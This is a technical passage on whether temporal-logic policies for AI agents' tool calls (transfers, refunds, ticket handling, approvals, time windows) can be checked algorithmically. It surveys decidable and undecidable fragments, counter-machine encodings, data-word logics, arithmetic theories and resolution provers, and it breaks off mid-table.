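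A state machine can describe more than universal rules can, including facts that the program around the policy adds and removes. Dougherty and colleagues use one to compare two versions of a policy. Version B contains version A if, in every state reachable under A, B permits every request that A permits and denies only requests that A also denies. For example, suppose the old rule lets reviewers read a paper's scores only after they have reviewed it, and the new rule lets them read the scores if the chair has assigned them the paper. The new rule permits everything the old one did only if nobody can review an unassigned paper, which is a fact about the environment that comparing the text of the rules would miss. Their algorithm tests each rule separately and, when it finds a difference, returns a request and a path of events that leads to it. If the environment has a fixed set of reviewers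 and papers, a result of "no difference" covers only that set, unless the model over-approximates the larger system or a small-domain argument shows that adding more values would not change the result.

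## Rules that need distinct values or exactly one call per step

Rule 5 requires that whoever pays an invoice has not approved it, and that somebody has. Its two halves are:

- (5a) ∀y ∀i G (pay(y, i) → ¬P approve(y, i))
- (5b) ∀y ∀i G (pay(y, i) → P ∃z approve(z, i))

Rule 5a is universal but not monodic, and rule 5b is monodic but not universal, so a rule set that contains both is in neither fragment.

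Rewriting the halves doesn't help. Suppose a approves invoice 1 and b approves invoice 2 in the same step. At the next step, each may pay the other's invoice but not their own. Swapping the two invoices at that step turns a permitted session into a forbidden one, and monodic formulas can't distinguish the two sessions, for the same reason as with the approved sales of rule 2. Universal rules can't express 5b either, because they remain true when we delete values from a session, but deleting the only approver leaves a payment that nobody approved.

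The test for acyclic argument types still covers rule 5, as long as people and invoices have separate types. If we added a rule that each approver must have been appointed by somebody, it would add an arrow from person to person, and the test would no longer give a bound.

The meaning of rule 5 also depends on how many calls a step can contain. Since P excludes the present step, the session {approve(z, i)} {approve(y, i), pay(y, i)} satisfies both halves of the rule, although y approves and pays the same invoice. The author can add ¬approve(y, i) to 5a or assume that every step contains exactly one call, but stating that assumption requires a formula that can distinguish one value from two.

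### Equality in monodic rules

Rule 5 makes the payer and the approver different people without using an equality sign, because one of them has approved the invoice and the other hasn't. Without equality, however, no formula can limit how many values have a property, because adding copies of a value doesn't change its truth. A rule that exactly one worker holds a lock at each step therefore needs equality:

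G ∃x (holds(x) ∧ ∀y (holds(y) → y = x))

This formula is monodic because no variable is free under G. But the quasimodel method has to add copies of values, and here a copy would break the rule.

*Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* reports that Wolter and Zakharyaschev found a finite set of axioms for the valid monodic formulas without equality. A search through all proofs will therefore eventually confirm any guarantee that such rules imply, even if the part inside each step is undecidable. With equality, there is in general no such proof system. Hampson and Kurucz note that satisfiability on infinite traces is then Σ¹₁-hard, even for monodic formulas with two variables and one-place predicates.

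Hampson and Kurucz show that a very small amount of counting is enough to make satisfiability undecidable in first-order temporal logic. Their formulas have a single variable, one-place predicates and only the future temporal operators "eventually" and "always". They add the quantifier "for some other value", which lets a formula state that exactly one value has a property. In first-order logic without time, adding this quantifier to formulas with two variables doesn't even raise the complexity of satisfiability.

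The proof uses counter machines, which have finitely many states and at least two counters that hold natural numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or tests whether a counter is zero, and then moves to another state. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it ever reaches a given state.

In terms of tickets, let opened(x) and closed(x) be facts that stay true once they become true. The value of a counter is the number of tickets that are opened but not closed. The rules for each instruction are as follows:

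- To add one, exactly one ticket that is not yet opened becomes opened, and no further ticket becomes closed.
- To subtract one, exactly one ticket that is not yet closed becomes closed, and no further ticket becomes opened.
- To pass a zero test, every opened ticket must be closed.

Without "exactly one", any number of tickets could become opened at once, and the counter would lose track of the machine.

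The result depends on whether the domain is fixed, as it has been so far, or may grow during a session:

| Traces | Fixed domain | Growing domain |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Undecidable | Decidable, but Ackermann-hard |
| Infinite | Undecidable (Σ¹₁-complete) | Undecidable |

A problem is Ackermann-hard if the time needed to solve it grows at least as fast as the Ackermann function, up to minor adjustments. This function eventually exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height. In a growing domain, a new ticket can appear that is already opened. The formula for adding one covers only tickets that exist at the present step, so a counter can go up undetected. A machine with such faulty counters is easier to analyse than one with exact counters.

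The decidable case with growing domains allows only future operators, though. If a rule author can also use the past operator P to require ∀x (opened(x) → P ¬opened(x)) at every step, each ticket must exist unopened before it can be opened. The counters are then exact again, and satisfiability is undecidable even on finite sessions.

A phrase such as "the account in the current call" has the same effect as "exactly one" because it refers to one value at each step, which can change between steps. In *Non-Rigid Designators in Modal and Temporal Free Description Logics*, Artale, Kontchakov and colleagues (2024) study such changing names in description logics, which describe classes of objects and the relations between them. They apply temporal operators only to classes, which corresponds to monodic formulas. If the domain is fixed and the rules must hold at every step, satisfiability is undecidable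 on finite traces, even with "next" as the only temporal operator. They attribute this to the unbounded counting that changing names allow from one step to another. The corresponding logic is decidable if each name always refers to the same object. A rule author can therefore safely name the finance director fd, as long as fd is the same person throughout the session.

### Where equality and uniqueness are safe

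Monodic formulas remain decidable even with equality in the packed fragment, where an event or a combination of events must connect the variables that a quantifier introduces. Hodkinson proved this in 2002, according to the abstracts in *Monodic fragments of predicate temporal logic*. He later proved that satisfiability takes doubly exponential time, the same as without equality, and that this bound also holds if domains must be finite.

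Packed formulas can compare values that occur in the same event. For example, the following rule forbids a transfer from an account to itself:

G ∀x ∀y (transfer(x, y) → ¬ x = y)

The packed fragment can't express that exactly one worker holds the lock. The formula would have to compare any two workers who hold it, and no event connects those two. This limit also follows from the fragment's decidability. The fragment contains all one-variable formulas, so if it could express "exactly one", it could express the rules for counter machines and would be undecidable.

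Checking can be faster when rules require exactly one predicate in a set to be true of each value, for example that every ticket is in exactly one of the states new, open, closed and refunded. This limits how many predicates are true of each value, not how many values a predicate is true of, so adding copies of a value still doesn't break the rule. *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* builds such conditions into monodic logic with one-place predicates. If three sets of four predicates describe each ticket and exactly one predicate in each set is true, a ticket has 4 · 4 · 4 = 64 possible combinations instead of 2¹² = 4,096. The running time is exponential in the number of combinations, so this reduction makes checking much faster.

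### Exactly one call per step

The assumption that each step holds exactly one call with one value per argument has two parts. For tools with one argument, "at most one call" means that two events in the same step must have the same tool and the same value:

- ∀x ∀y G (t(x) ∧ t(y) → x = y), for every tool t
- ∀x ∀y G ¬(t(x) ∧ u(y)), for every two different tools t and u

These rules need equality, but they are universal, so the small-domain argument still applies. Deleting values can remove calls but can't add a second call to a step.

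The "at least one call" requirement breaks the argument because it requires a value at every step. Suppose the agent's only tool opens tickets, and it may open each ticket only once: ∀x G (open(x) → ¬X F open(x)). One ticket is enough for a session of any length if steps can be empty, but if every step must contain a call, a ten-step session needs ten tickets and an infinite trace needs infinitely many.

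In combination with a few ordinary rules, this makes checking undecidable. Suppose an agent handles two queues of tickets, with separate tools for each queue. For each queue, the author writes:

- The agent closes only tickets that it has opened: ∀x G (close(x) → P open(x)).
- It opens each ticket at most once and closes each ticket at most once.
- It audits the queue only when it has closed every ticket it opened there: ∀x ∀y G (audit(y) ∧ P open(x) → P close(x)).

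The author also describes a workflow by fixing the first tool and listing which tools may not directly follow which others, as in ∀x ∀y G (t(x) → ¬X u(y)). A tool may have several versions, one for each stage of the workflow.

If every step has exactly one call, the number of open tickets in each queue works as a counter. Opening a ticket adds one, closing a ticket subtracts one, and an audit checks that the count is zero. The workflow can represent a counter machine's program, so the agent can reach the last tool exactly when the machine halts. This is a version of Demri and Lazić's encoding in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*.

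All these rules are universal, and once the quantifiers have moved inside G, they are also monodic and contain no equality. If steps may hold several calls or none, either of the two earlier methods can check them. Assuming that each step holds exactly one call by itself makes checking them undecidable.

An author can often avoid assuming exactly one call per step. Rules 1 to 5 don't use "next" and restrict only steps that contain a call. For such rules, a program can require at most one call per step, allow empty steps, and apply the small-domain argument or its extension to acyclic types. If it finds a session that reaches the goal, it deletes the empty steps. The order of the calls stays the same, so the session still obeys the rules and now has exactly one call per step. This method doesn't work for a workflow with "directly after", because an empty step may be all that separates two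 calls that must not follow each other.

### Sessions as data words

If each call has a single argument, a session with one call per step is a data word, which is a finite or infinite sequence where each position has a letter from a finite alphabet and a value from an infinite set. The letter is the tool and the value is the argument. For example, the session {lookup(a)} {lookup(b)} {transfer(a)} is the data word (lookup, a) (lookup, b) (transfer, a). Rules can test whether two positions have the same value, but nothing else about the values. All positions with a given value form a class, which here is the history of one account.

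Logics for data words assume one call per step, so they must restrict something else to remain decidable. Some restrict how a formula can store values, and others restrict how many positions it can compare.

### Storing a value in a register

The logic that Demri and Lazić study adds registers to propositional temporal logic. The operator ↓ stores the value of the current call in a register, and ↑ is true at a later or earlier position if the value there equals the stored one. Rule 4, which forbids refunds of closed tickets, becomes:

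G (close → ↓ G ¬(refund ∧ ↑))

At each close call, the formula stores the ticket and then forbids every later refund with the same value. The rule that every double charge must lead to a refund has the same structure, G (double → ↓ F (refund ∧ ↑)). Rule 1 has to look back:

G (transfer → ↓ P (lookup ∧ ↑))

Demri and Lazić determine exactly which combinations are decidable. The results are the same whether the future operators include "until" or only "next" and "eventually".

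| Formulas | Finite sessions | Infinite traces |
|---|---|---|
| One register, future operators | Decidable, not primitive recursive | Undecidable, but a search can confirm every unsatisfiable rule set |
| One register, future and past operators | Undecidable, but a search can confirm every satisfiable rule set | Undecidable (Σ¹₁-complete) |
| Two registers, future operators | Undecidable, but a search can confirm every satisfiable rule set | Undecidable (Σ¹₁-complete) |

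A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed when each loop starts. Every tower of exponentials of fixed height is primitive recursive. A problem's complexity is "not primitive recursive" if no primitive recursive function bounds the running time of any algorithm that solves it.

The decidable case covers rule 4 and the refund of double charges but not rule 1. With one register and future operators, a formula can express every condition on the two queues except that the agent closes only tickets it has opened. This condition has the same form as rule 1. Without it, the agent can close a ticket it never opened, which lets the counter machine subtract one from a counter at zero and leave it at zero. If one register and future operators could express rule 1, they could also exclude this error, and satisfiability would be undecidable.

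Such errors are also why the decision procedure halts. Demri and Lazić translate a formula into an automaton whose counters record how many values have each set of outstanding obligations. The counters may go up by mistake, but that only adds obligations, so it can't make an impossible rule set seem possible. We need to consider only the error in which subtracting one from zero leaves zero. With this error allowed, subtraction never fails, and lower counters pass every zero test that higher ones pass, so lower counters are never a disadvantage.

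A program can therefore explore the automaton's runs and abandon one when it returns to an earlier state with no counter lower than before, because anything possible from the new situation was already possible from the earlier one. Dickson's lemma guarantees that every infinite run contains such a return, so the program eventually stops exploring each run. But a run can be very long before the first such return, which explains the enormous amount of computation required.

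On finite sessions, the procedure also works for rules that use one register and only past operators, because reading a session from its last call to its first swaps past and future. Rules 1 and 3 already have this form, and rule 4 does when written as a ban on refunding a ticket that was closed earlier. Adding the rule about double charges, which uses future operators, makes the rule set mix both directions, so it falls outside the decidable case.

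A logic can use quantified variables instead of registers, as FO-LTL does. Grumberg, Kupferman and Sheinvald studied temporal logics of this kind, and Song and Wu continued this work in 2014. A register can store only the value of a call that the formula has reached, whereas a variable ranges over all values. The example with two queues shows that a single "for every x" in front is enough for undecidability on data words. Its rules need no other quantifier because the value in an audit call doesn't matter and the workflow concerns only the tools.

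"There is" quantifiers cause no such problem if they all come at the start of the formula. To satisfy ∃x ∃y φ, where φ has no quantifiers, a program only has to track which calls use x, which use y and which use another value, and it can treat these facts as propositions. A program can therefore easily look for a session that breaks one given rule of the form "for every x", but to check whether the other rules allow that session, it has to handle "for every" quantifiers again.

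### Comparing two positions

Bojańczyk, David and colleagues, in *Two-Variable Logic on Data Words*, limit the number of positions that a formula can refer to at once. Their variables x and y stand for steps of the session, not for accounts or tickets. A formula can state which tool each step calls, whether x comes before y or directly before it, and whether both have the same value, written x ∼ y. Rule 1 becomes:

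∀x (transfer(x) → ∃y (lookup(y) ∧ y < x ∧ x ∼ y))

Two-variable logic can express the rule "For every transfer step x, there is an earlier lookup step y with the same account." Rule 3 has the same form, and rule 4 becomes ∀x ∀y (close(x) ∧ refund(y) ∧ x < y → ¬ x ∼ y). The rule about double charges is also easy to write, with y after x. Two-variable logic can therefore combine rules that look back with rules that look ahead, and it is decidable on both finite and infinite data words. With one register, combining the two kinds of rules is undecidable.

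To decide satisfiability on finite sessions, Bojańczyk and colleagues first translate the formula into a data automaton, which consists of two ordinary finite automata. The base automaton reads the sequence of tools, ignores the values and adds a mark to each position. The class automaton then reads the marked positions of each class separately and must accept every class. For the rule about double charges, the class automaton reads the history of each ticket and accepts if every double charge has a later refund.

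There may be any number of tickets, so a program can't store the state of the class automaton for each one. The number of tickets in each state is enough, so the program keeps one counter per state. When a new ticket has a double charge, the counter for "refund due" goes up by one. When the agent refunds the charge, that counter goes down by one and the counter for "settled" goes up by one. The session may end only if no ticket is in a state that the class automaton rejects.

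These counters can't go below zero, and the program tests them for zero only at the end. The program is therefore essentially a vector addition system, which has a fixed number of counters and a list of moves that each add to some counters and subtract from others. The question is whether some sequence of moves leads from one given setting of the counters to another. This is equivalent to the reachability problem for Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes. Mayr and Kosaraju proved in the early 1980s that it is decidable.

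The translation takes doubly exponential time, as *The reachability problem for vector addition systems with a stack* (2013) also reports. Bojańczyk and colleagues give a polynomial-time translation in the opposite direction, so two-variable logic is at least as hard as reachability. Czerwiński, Lasota and colleagues later proved in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (2019) that no fixed tower of exponentials is enough time for reachability. Jérôme Leroux strengthened this result in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021). By the polynomial-time translation, satisfiability of two-variable logic isn't primitive recursive either.

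This complexity arises only if formulas use both "before" and "directly before". With "before" alone, satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. Rules 1, 3 and 4 and the rule about double charges need only "before", so an author who avoids "directly before" avoids the worst case. With "directly before" alone, satisfiability is known to take at most doubly exponential nondeterministic time, but such formulas can't express the rules about earlier calls.

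Two-variable logic also remains decidable if formulas can refer to the next position with the same value. This helps with approvals that cover only one call. If approvals and transfers are the only tools, an author can require that, for each transfer, the previous call with the same account was an approval. Two transfers to one account without a new approval for it in between then break the rule, even if the agent makes calls for other accounts between them.

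### Calls with two values

Rule 2 falls outside this logic because each call has two values, a stock and a number of shares. Formulas then need one relation for "same stock", ∼₁, and another for "same number", ∼₂:

∀x (sell(x) → ∃y (approve(y) ∧ y < x ∧ x ∼₁ y ∧ x ∼₂ y))

The formula has only two variables, but Bojańczyk and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable with two such relations. Their proof uses sequences of calls whose pairs of values form a chain:

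(a₁, b₁) (a₁, b₂) (a₂, b₂) (a₂, b₃) (a₃, b₃) …

Neighbouring pairs in a chain alternate between sharing their first value and sharing their second. Since each value links exactly two neighbours, the links determine the order of the calls. The rules require two such chains to contain the same pairs with the same letters, so the two sequences of letters must be identical. One chain spells out the left-hand strings of Post's correspondence problem and the other spells out the right-hand strings, so a session that obeys the rules exists exactly when the problem has a solution.

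An author might try to split each sale into two steps, one for the stock and one for the number. Matching a sale with an approval then involves four positions, because the two stock steps must agree and so must the two number steps. Two variables aren't enough to connect four positions in general, and with three variables satisfiability is undecidable even if formulas can't use "before". An author can still check rule 2 in the earlier ways, by treating each stock and number together as one order or, when steps may be empty, by using the small-domain argument.

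Comparing values by size also makes two-variable logic on data words undecidable, so this logic can't handle rule 6, which limits a refund to the original charge.

### Events in between

Two variables are also too few for some rules about a single value. Suppose that no audit may take place between the opening and the closing of a ticket. The rule concerns three positions, and the audit usually has a different value from the other two. Guha and Rishal (2026), in *Set Automata and Limits of Decidability of Two-Variable Logic on Data Words*, note that two-variable logic can't express such a condition, although one register with future operators can:

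G (open → ↓ ¬F (audit ∧ F (close ∧ ↑)))

An extension of two-variable logic adds conditions on the sequence of tools called between two calls that have the same value. The logic stays decidable with a single condition, such as "no audit in between". Two independent conditions can make it undecidable, as in the example with two queues, where an audit of one queue doesn't affect the other.

Guha and Rishal use the algebraic structure that describes how the conditions combine to find the exact boundary between decidable and undecidable cases. For simple bans on events in between, the logic stays decidable if the events can be ranked so that each has all the effects of those below it. For example, if a full audit requires both queues to be empty and a partial audit requires only the first to be empty, the full audit has every effect of the partial one, so satisfiability is decidable. If an audit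 of the second queue alone replaces the full audit, neither audit has all the effects of the other, and no algorithm can check every rule set of this kind.

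## Rules with amounts and time windows

Rule 6, that a refund may not exceed the original charge, compares two numbers by size. A version of rule 1 with a time window, "Transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the last hour", also does this because it limits the difference between two times. The methods described so far test only whether two values are equal.

### Numbers that change from step to step

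Temporal logic modulo theories replaces the propositions of temporal logic with formulas about numbers or other data. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) defines it for finite traces. A theory fixes what the symbols in these formulas mean. For example, linear integer arithmetic is the decidable theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison but no multiplication.

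The rules share a fixed list of data variables, each with one value per step. If x is the agent's current offer and ○x is its next offer, G (○x > x) requires every offer to be higher than the one before. At the last step, ○x has no value. One version of ○ makes a comparison containing ○x true there, and another makes it false. The examples below use the first version under G and the second under F.

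A quantifier may range over the numbers at a single step, but its scope may not contain a temporal operator. A formula therefore can't quantify over all accounts and constrain the history of each, as rule 1 does. The rules can carry from one step to the next only what fits in their variables.

Three variables are enough to imitate a counter machine. Let c and d be the two counters and p the number of the current instruction. If instruction 3 adds one to c, and instruction 5 tests whether c is zero and otherwise subtracts one, the formulas are:

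- p = 3 → ○c = c + 1 ∧ ○d = d ∧ ○p = 4
- p = 5 ∧ c = 0 → ○c = c ∧ ○d = d ∧ ○p = 7
- p = 5 ∧ c > 0 → ○c = c − 1 ∧ ○d = d ∧ ○p = 6

Let M be the conjunction of the formulas for all instructions, and let instruction 9 be the halt instruction. Some finite trace satisfies p = 1 ∧ c = 0 ∧ d = 0 ∧ (M U p = 9) exactly when the machine halts, so satisfiability is undecidable. Geatti and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Helmert's proof that planning with numbers is undecidable. Ordinary rules can also create such counters, as the rules for the two ticket queues did.

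The problem is difficult because the length of the session is unknown. For a fixed length k, a program can make k copies of each variable and pass the resulting formula to an SMT solver, which checks whether a formula over a theory such as arithmetic can be satisfied. If the theory is decidable, the solver always returns a result. By trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program eventually finds a compliant session if one exists, but it may run forever if none does, so the problem is only semi-decidable.

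### When the search can stop

Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023), in *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories*, add a test for abandoning hopeless attempts. One of their examples, with different numbers, describes a negotiation. The buyer's bid x starts below 100 and never rises, the seller's price y starts at 101 and rises at every step, and the two must eventually meet:

x < 100 ∧ y = 101 ∧ ((○x ≤ x ∧ ○y > y) U x = y)

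The bid and the price can never be equal, but an attempt of any length is consistent until it requires them to be. A program that only extends its attempts would therefore never stop. The new test summarises the past in a *history constraint*, a formula about the present values alone, which the program obtains by eliminating all earlier values. The history constraint is x < 100 ∧ y > 101 after one step and after two, and the remaining task is still to reach x = y.

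The program abandons an attempt if its remaining tasks are the same as at an earlier step and the current history constraint implies the earlier one. As with the counters for data words, anything that could still happen was already possible at the earlier step, so abandoning the attempt never removes the shortest compliant session.

A formula has *finite memory* if only finitely many history constraints can arise, counting equivalent ones once. The search then always ends. No algorithm can decide for every formula whether it has finite memory, but each of the following restrictions guarantees it.

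| Restriction | What the rules may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison across steps | Arithmetic within a step, but no ○ | Refund and fee together never exceed 500: G (r + f ≤ 500) |
| Only "eventually" and "next" | Any arithmetic and ○, but no G or U | At some point the next refund is more than twice the present one: F (○r > r + r) |
| Bounded lookback | Any arithmetic, if chains of linked values have a fixed maximum length | Each receipt shows the previous payment plus a fee of 2: G (○b = a + 2) |
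| Comparisons only | Rational numbers; under G and to the left of U, only =, ≠, < and ≤ between variables or constants | Two bids rise until their sum exceeds 10,000: (○x > x ∧ ○y > y) U (x + y > 10,000) |
| Remainders only | Whole numbers; under G and to the left of U, only equality, comparison with constants and equality of remainders | Each report falls on the same weekday as the last: G (○t ≡₇ t), where t is the number of the day |

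Numbers add nothing to propositional temporal logic if the rules don't compare them across steps. A solver can work out in advance which conditions can be true together at one step, and a program can then treat the conditions as propositions. The second restriction allows goals and the negations of bans, but not bans.

The test for bounded lookback draws a line between any two values that the same condition links, and merges values that the rules set equal. In the receipt example, a line connects each payment only with the next receipt, so no chain has more than one line. Adding a rule that each payment must equal the current receipt, G (a = b), joins the lines into a chain as long as the session. The amounts then go up by two at every step, as in a counter. A program can test whether all chains have at most k lines for a given k, but no algorithm can determine whether some such k exists.

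Comparisons are safe because a fixed list of variables and constants allows only finitely many of them, and eliminating past values leaves only comparisons between the remaining ones. The elimination step needs rational numbers, because for whole numbers x < y < z means that z is at least x + 2, and longer chains produce larger gaps. Even so, according to Geatti and colleagues, Stéphane Demri and Deepak D'Souza proved in 2007 that satisfiability takes only polynomial memory for both rational and whole numbers if every condition in the formula is a plain comparison. An author who counts in cents can also check the rules over the rationals, because if no compliant session exists there, none exists in cents.

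Rules about whole numbers are harder to check if the agent must be able to comply whatever the tools return. Winkler (2025) studies this problem in *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback*, where the environment sets some variables and the agent sets others. In one example, a user must choose a limit today that is above tomorrow's resource use. She can do so if use rises by at most 2 a day, but otherwise no choice is safe. Whether a suitable strategy exists is undecidable even for plain comparisons between whole numbers. It is decidable for comparisons between rationals, for rules with no comparison across steps, and for bounded lookback.

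### Rule 6 for one charge and for many

For a session about a single charge, let c be the amount of the charge and r the amount of the current refund. Rule 6 becomes G (○c = c) ∧ G (refund → r ≤ c), which contains only plain comparisons. It also has bounded lookback, because all the copies of c merge into one value and the longest chain runs from one refund through c to another. A rule author can therefore add arithmetic, such as r ≤ c − 2 to withhold a fee of 2. Three charges need three variables like c, so a fixed list of variables can't cover an unlimited number of charges.

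*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) solves part of this problem with functions. If x is the charge being refunded, rule 6 becomes G (refund → r ≤ amount(x)), where amount works like a table with a row for every charge. The paper's procedure always halts if the rules compare numbers without calculating, no function takes a number as input, and no chain of functions leads from a type back to itself. The amount function meets these conditions, but a function from each ticket to its parent ticket fails the last one because it maps tickets to tickets.

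The procedure determines whether a session so far can still end up obeying the rules. It works backwards from the accepting states of an automaton and computes, for each state, a condition on the current values. In one example, a buying agent must always hold the cheapest concert ticket it has seen, and must finish with ticket t123, which costs 100. Once the agent holds a ticket for less than 100, it can no longer satisfy the rules. These rules don't have bounded lookback, because they link the prices of any number of tickets, but they contain only comparisons. The same backward search decides satisfiability, since it reaches the automaton's initial state exactly when some session obeys the rules.

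New rows may appear in the table during a session, but existing rows can't change, so a known ticket can't get a new price. Gianola and colleagues leave such changes to future work. The formula with amount(x) doesn't require the charge to have happened during the session, because the variables can't store an unlimited set of past charges.

With charge events, FO-LTL can state the whole rule:

- (6a) ∀x ∀r ∀b G (refund(x, r) ∧ P charge(x, b) → r ≤ b)
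- (6b) ∀x ∀r G (refund(x, r) → P ∃b charge(x, b))

These formulas have the same structure as the two halves of rule 5. The argument about discarding values still works because deleting events doesn't change which of two remaining amounts is larger, and 6b gives only an arrow from charges to amounts. To check whether refunds are possible, a program needs one charge x₀, one refund amount r₀ and one original amount b₀. It grounds the rules and tries each possible order of the two amounts. With r₀ < b₀, it finds the session {charge(x₀, b₀)} {refund(x₀, r₀)}.

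Rule 6, together with other rules of this kind, is therefore decidable for any number of charges if the rules only compare amounts and every amount in a rule is a constant or occurs in one of that rule's calls. The argument fails if rules can also add amounts, because if a rule contains b + 1, the domain must also contain b + 2, b + 3 and so on.

### Time windows without data

To express time windows, give each step a timestamp that is never smaller than the one before. The result is a timed word. Metric temporal logic attaches an interval to each temporal operator, so that P≤1h means "at some earlier step within the last hour". For a single account a, the windowed version of rule 1 is

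G (transfer(a) → P≤1h lookup(a))

One clock, reset at each lookup, is enough to check a rule that allows a transfer only within an hour of the last lookup. A finite automaton with a fixed number of such clocks is called a timed automaton. *A Theory of Timed Automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) proves that a program can determine whether a timed automaton accepts at least one sequence of timed events, even if times are real numbers.

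Other rules need an unlimited number of stopwatches. For example, if every double charge must be refunded exactly one hour later, each one needs its own stopwatch, and any number can occur within an hour. Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell showed in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* (2007) that satisfiability for this logic with future operators is still decidable on finite timed words with real-valued time, although its complexity isn't primitive recursive. Their proof uses Higman's lemma, which extends Dickson's lemma from counters to sequences.

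Rules that use "exactly one hour later" can copy all the calls of one hour into the next, so the calls within an hour can represent a program's memory. With future operators alone, no rule can forbid extra calls in the copy, so on finite traces the memory is as unreliable as the faulty counters in the previous section. Adding a past rule that each call in the copy must have a match exactly one hour earlier removes these errors and makes satisfiability undecidable. On infinite traces, satisfiability is undecidable even with future operators alone, as Ouaknine and Worrell proved in *On Metric Temporal Logic and Faulty Turing Machines* (2006). They also have a method for checking systems on infinite traces against safety formulas, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps.

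Most agent rules set a deadline, such as "within an hour", rather than an exact time, such as "exactly an hour later". Alur, Feder and Henzinger proved in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (1996) that checking satisfiability takes only exponential memory if no time interval consists of a single point. Alur and Henzinger had already given a procedure for a real-time logic with past operators in *Back to the Future* (1992).

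Exact deadlines also keep the problem decidable if timestamps are whole numbers. A timer that tracks the last hour in seconds then needs only 3,602 values, which are 0 to 3,600 and "longer". If a refund is due exactly one hour after each double charge, a program records whether a double charge occurred in each of the last 3,600 seconds. Alur and Henzinger proved in *Real-Time Logics* (1993) that satisfiability over whole-number time is EXPSPACE-complete.

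| Propositional rules with windows | Finite traces | Infinite traces |
|---|---|---|
| Real-valued time, future operators | Decidable, not primitive recursive | Undecidable |
| Real-valued time, future and past operators | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Real-valued time, no exact times | Decidable | Decidable |
| Whole-number time | Decidable | Decidable |

### Time windows with data

Quantified over all accounts, rule 1 with a time window is ∀x G (transfer(x) → P≤1h lookup(x)). This rule is universal. The small-domain argument deletes events but keeps every step with its timestamp, so it also covers rules with windows. Grounding gives propositional rules without exact times, so the windowed versions of rules 1 to 4 are decidable even with real-valued time.

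Suppose an approval needs a quote for the same stock within the last hour, and a sale needs a matching approval within the last hour. A checker needs to consider only one stock and one number of shares to prove that every sale has a quote within the last two hours, and to show that a sale can be made without one in the last hour. For example, the agent can get a quote at 9:00, get an approval at 9:45, and sell at 10:30.

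A window is a problem when it applies to an open field, because storing the first approver of an invoice is no longer enough once the approval expires. But the formula P≤1h ∃z approve(z, i) has only one free variable, so the monodic method still applies with whole-number time. The type of an invoice then also includes the number of seconds since its last approval, up to 3,600. With real-valued time, this number has infinitely many possible values, so a finite set of types can't cover them.

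Exact complexities are known for similar rules in metric temporal description logics, which apply time windows only to classes of objects. *On Metric Temporal Description Logics* (Gutiérrez-Basulto, Jung and Ozaki, 2016) gives them for several such logics over whole-number time. For those based on metric temporal logic, checking satisfiability takes from exponential to doubly exponential memory, depending on the logic.

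Without restrictions on the quantifiers, checking rules becomes undecidable again, as in full first-order logic. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, covers policies over whole-number timestamps, such as "No door may open if the same door opened two to five time units earlier." Evaluating such a policy on a session so far is straightforward, but it is undecidable whether an enforcer can always prevent violations of a given policy by suppressing some events and causing others. The proof relies on the undecidability of validity in first-order logic. The paper also defines a restricted form in which every policy is enforceable, and every enforceable policy in the paper's language is equivalent to one in this form. Policy authors who use it therefore don't need to test whether their policies are enforceable.

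### Why a 24-hour limit is not enough

A policy language may limit every window to 24 hours. The policy engine can then discard its records of older calls, but the limit doesn't make rule sets decidable, because any number of calls with any number of values can occur within 24 hours.

If sessions also end after 24 hours, "earlier" and "within the last 24 hours" mean the same thing. With real-valued time, or if several steps may share a timestamp, any finite number of steps can fit within a minute. An algorithm that could check all rule sets with windows could therefore also check all rule sets without windows on finite sessions, which no algorithm can do. In the example with two ticket queues and exactly one call per step, the agent could complete a counter machine's entire run before any call expired.

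A limit on the number of calls in a session makes checking possible in principle. For example, if the engine accepts at most ten calls per second and ends sessions after 24 hours, a session has at most 864,000 calls. There are still far too many possible sessions to try one by one.

Rules that count calls don't need arithmetic if the limit is small and fixed. "At most three refunds per customer" forbids a fourth refund, so an author can treat the first, second, third and fourth refund as distinct events:

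∀x G ¬(refund(x) ∧ P (refund(x) ∧ P (refund(x) ∧ P refund(x))))

This formula counts steps with a refund, so its count of refunds is correct only if each customer gets at most one per step. It is universal and monodic.

A limit on a sum can't be unfolded in this way, because any number of small refunds may fit below it. It needs a running total s with ○s = s + r. A single total that never decreases doesn't prevent the search from ending. If refunds may be any non-negative rational amounts and the total starts at 0, the history constraint after every step is s ≥ 0. Separate totals for an unlimited number of customers don't fit into a fixed list of variables. A total for the last 24 hours must also go down when a refund leaves the window, so the rules have to carry forward the amount and time of every refund within it.

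## What existing solvers do with such rule sets

The table of types for a single ticket, worked out by hand, showed that Rules 3 and 4 together make refunds a dead action. Several kinds of program can make the same check. Theorem provers for monodic logic work directly on the quantified rules, propositional solvers work on grounded rules, and SMT-based solvers add arithmetic. Some are guaranteed to halt only when the answer is "satisfiable", and not all of them show the rules' author a session or a conflict.

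### Rules 3 and 4 in a theorem prover's normal form

A program that searched through all sets of types would have to consider doubly exponentially many of them. The existing provers for monodic logic use resolution instead, which derives new statements from pairs of old ones. For example, a prover can combine "x is closed or refunded" and "x is not closed or its owner is notified" to derive "x is refunded or its owner is notified". The rules are unsatisfiable if the prover reaches a contradiction, and satisfiable if it can derive nothing new without having reached one.

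Degtyarev, Fisher and Konev extended this method to monodic rules in *Monodic Temporal Resolution*. They first rewrite the rules in a normal form with four parts. The initial part describes step 0, the universal part describes every step, the step part links each step to the next, and the eventuality part lists what must keep happening. New one-place predicates replace the temporal subformulas, as surrogates do in the quasimodel method. The rewriting lengthens the rule set at most linearly.

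The normal form has no past operators, so rule 3 needs a predicate, fresh(x), to mean "nobody has closed x at an earlier step". In the version below, banned(x) means x may never be refunded from now on, due(x) means x is still waiting for a refund, and t is the ticket whose refund the author asks about.

| Part | Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
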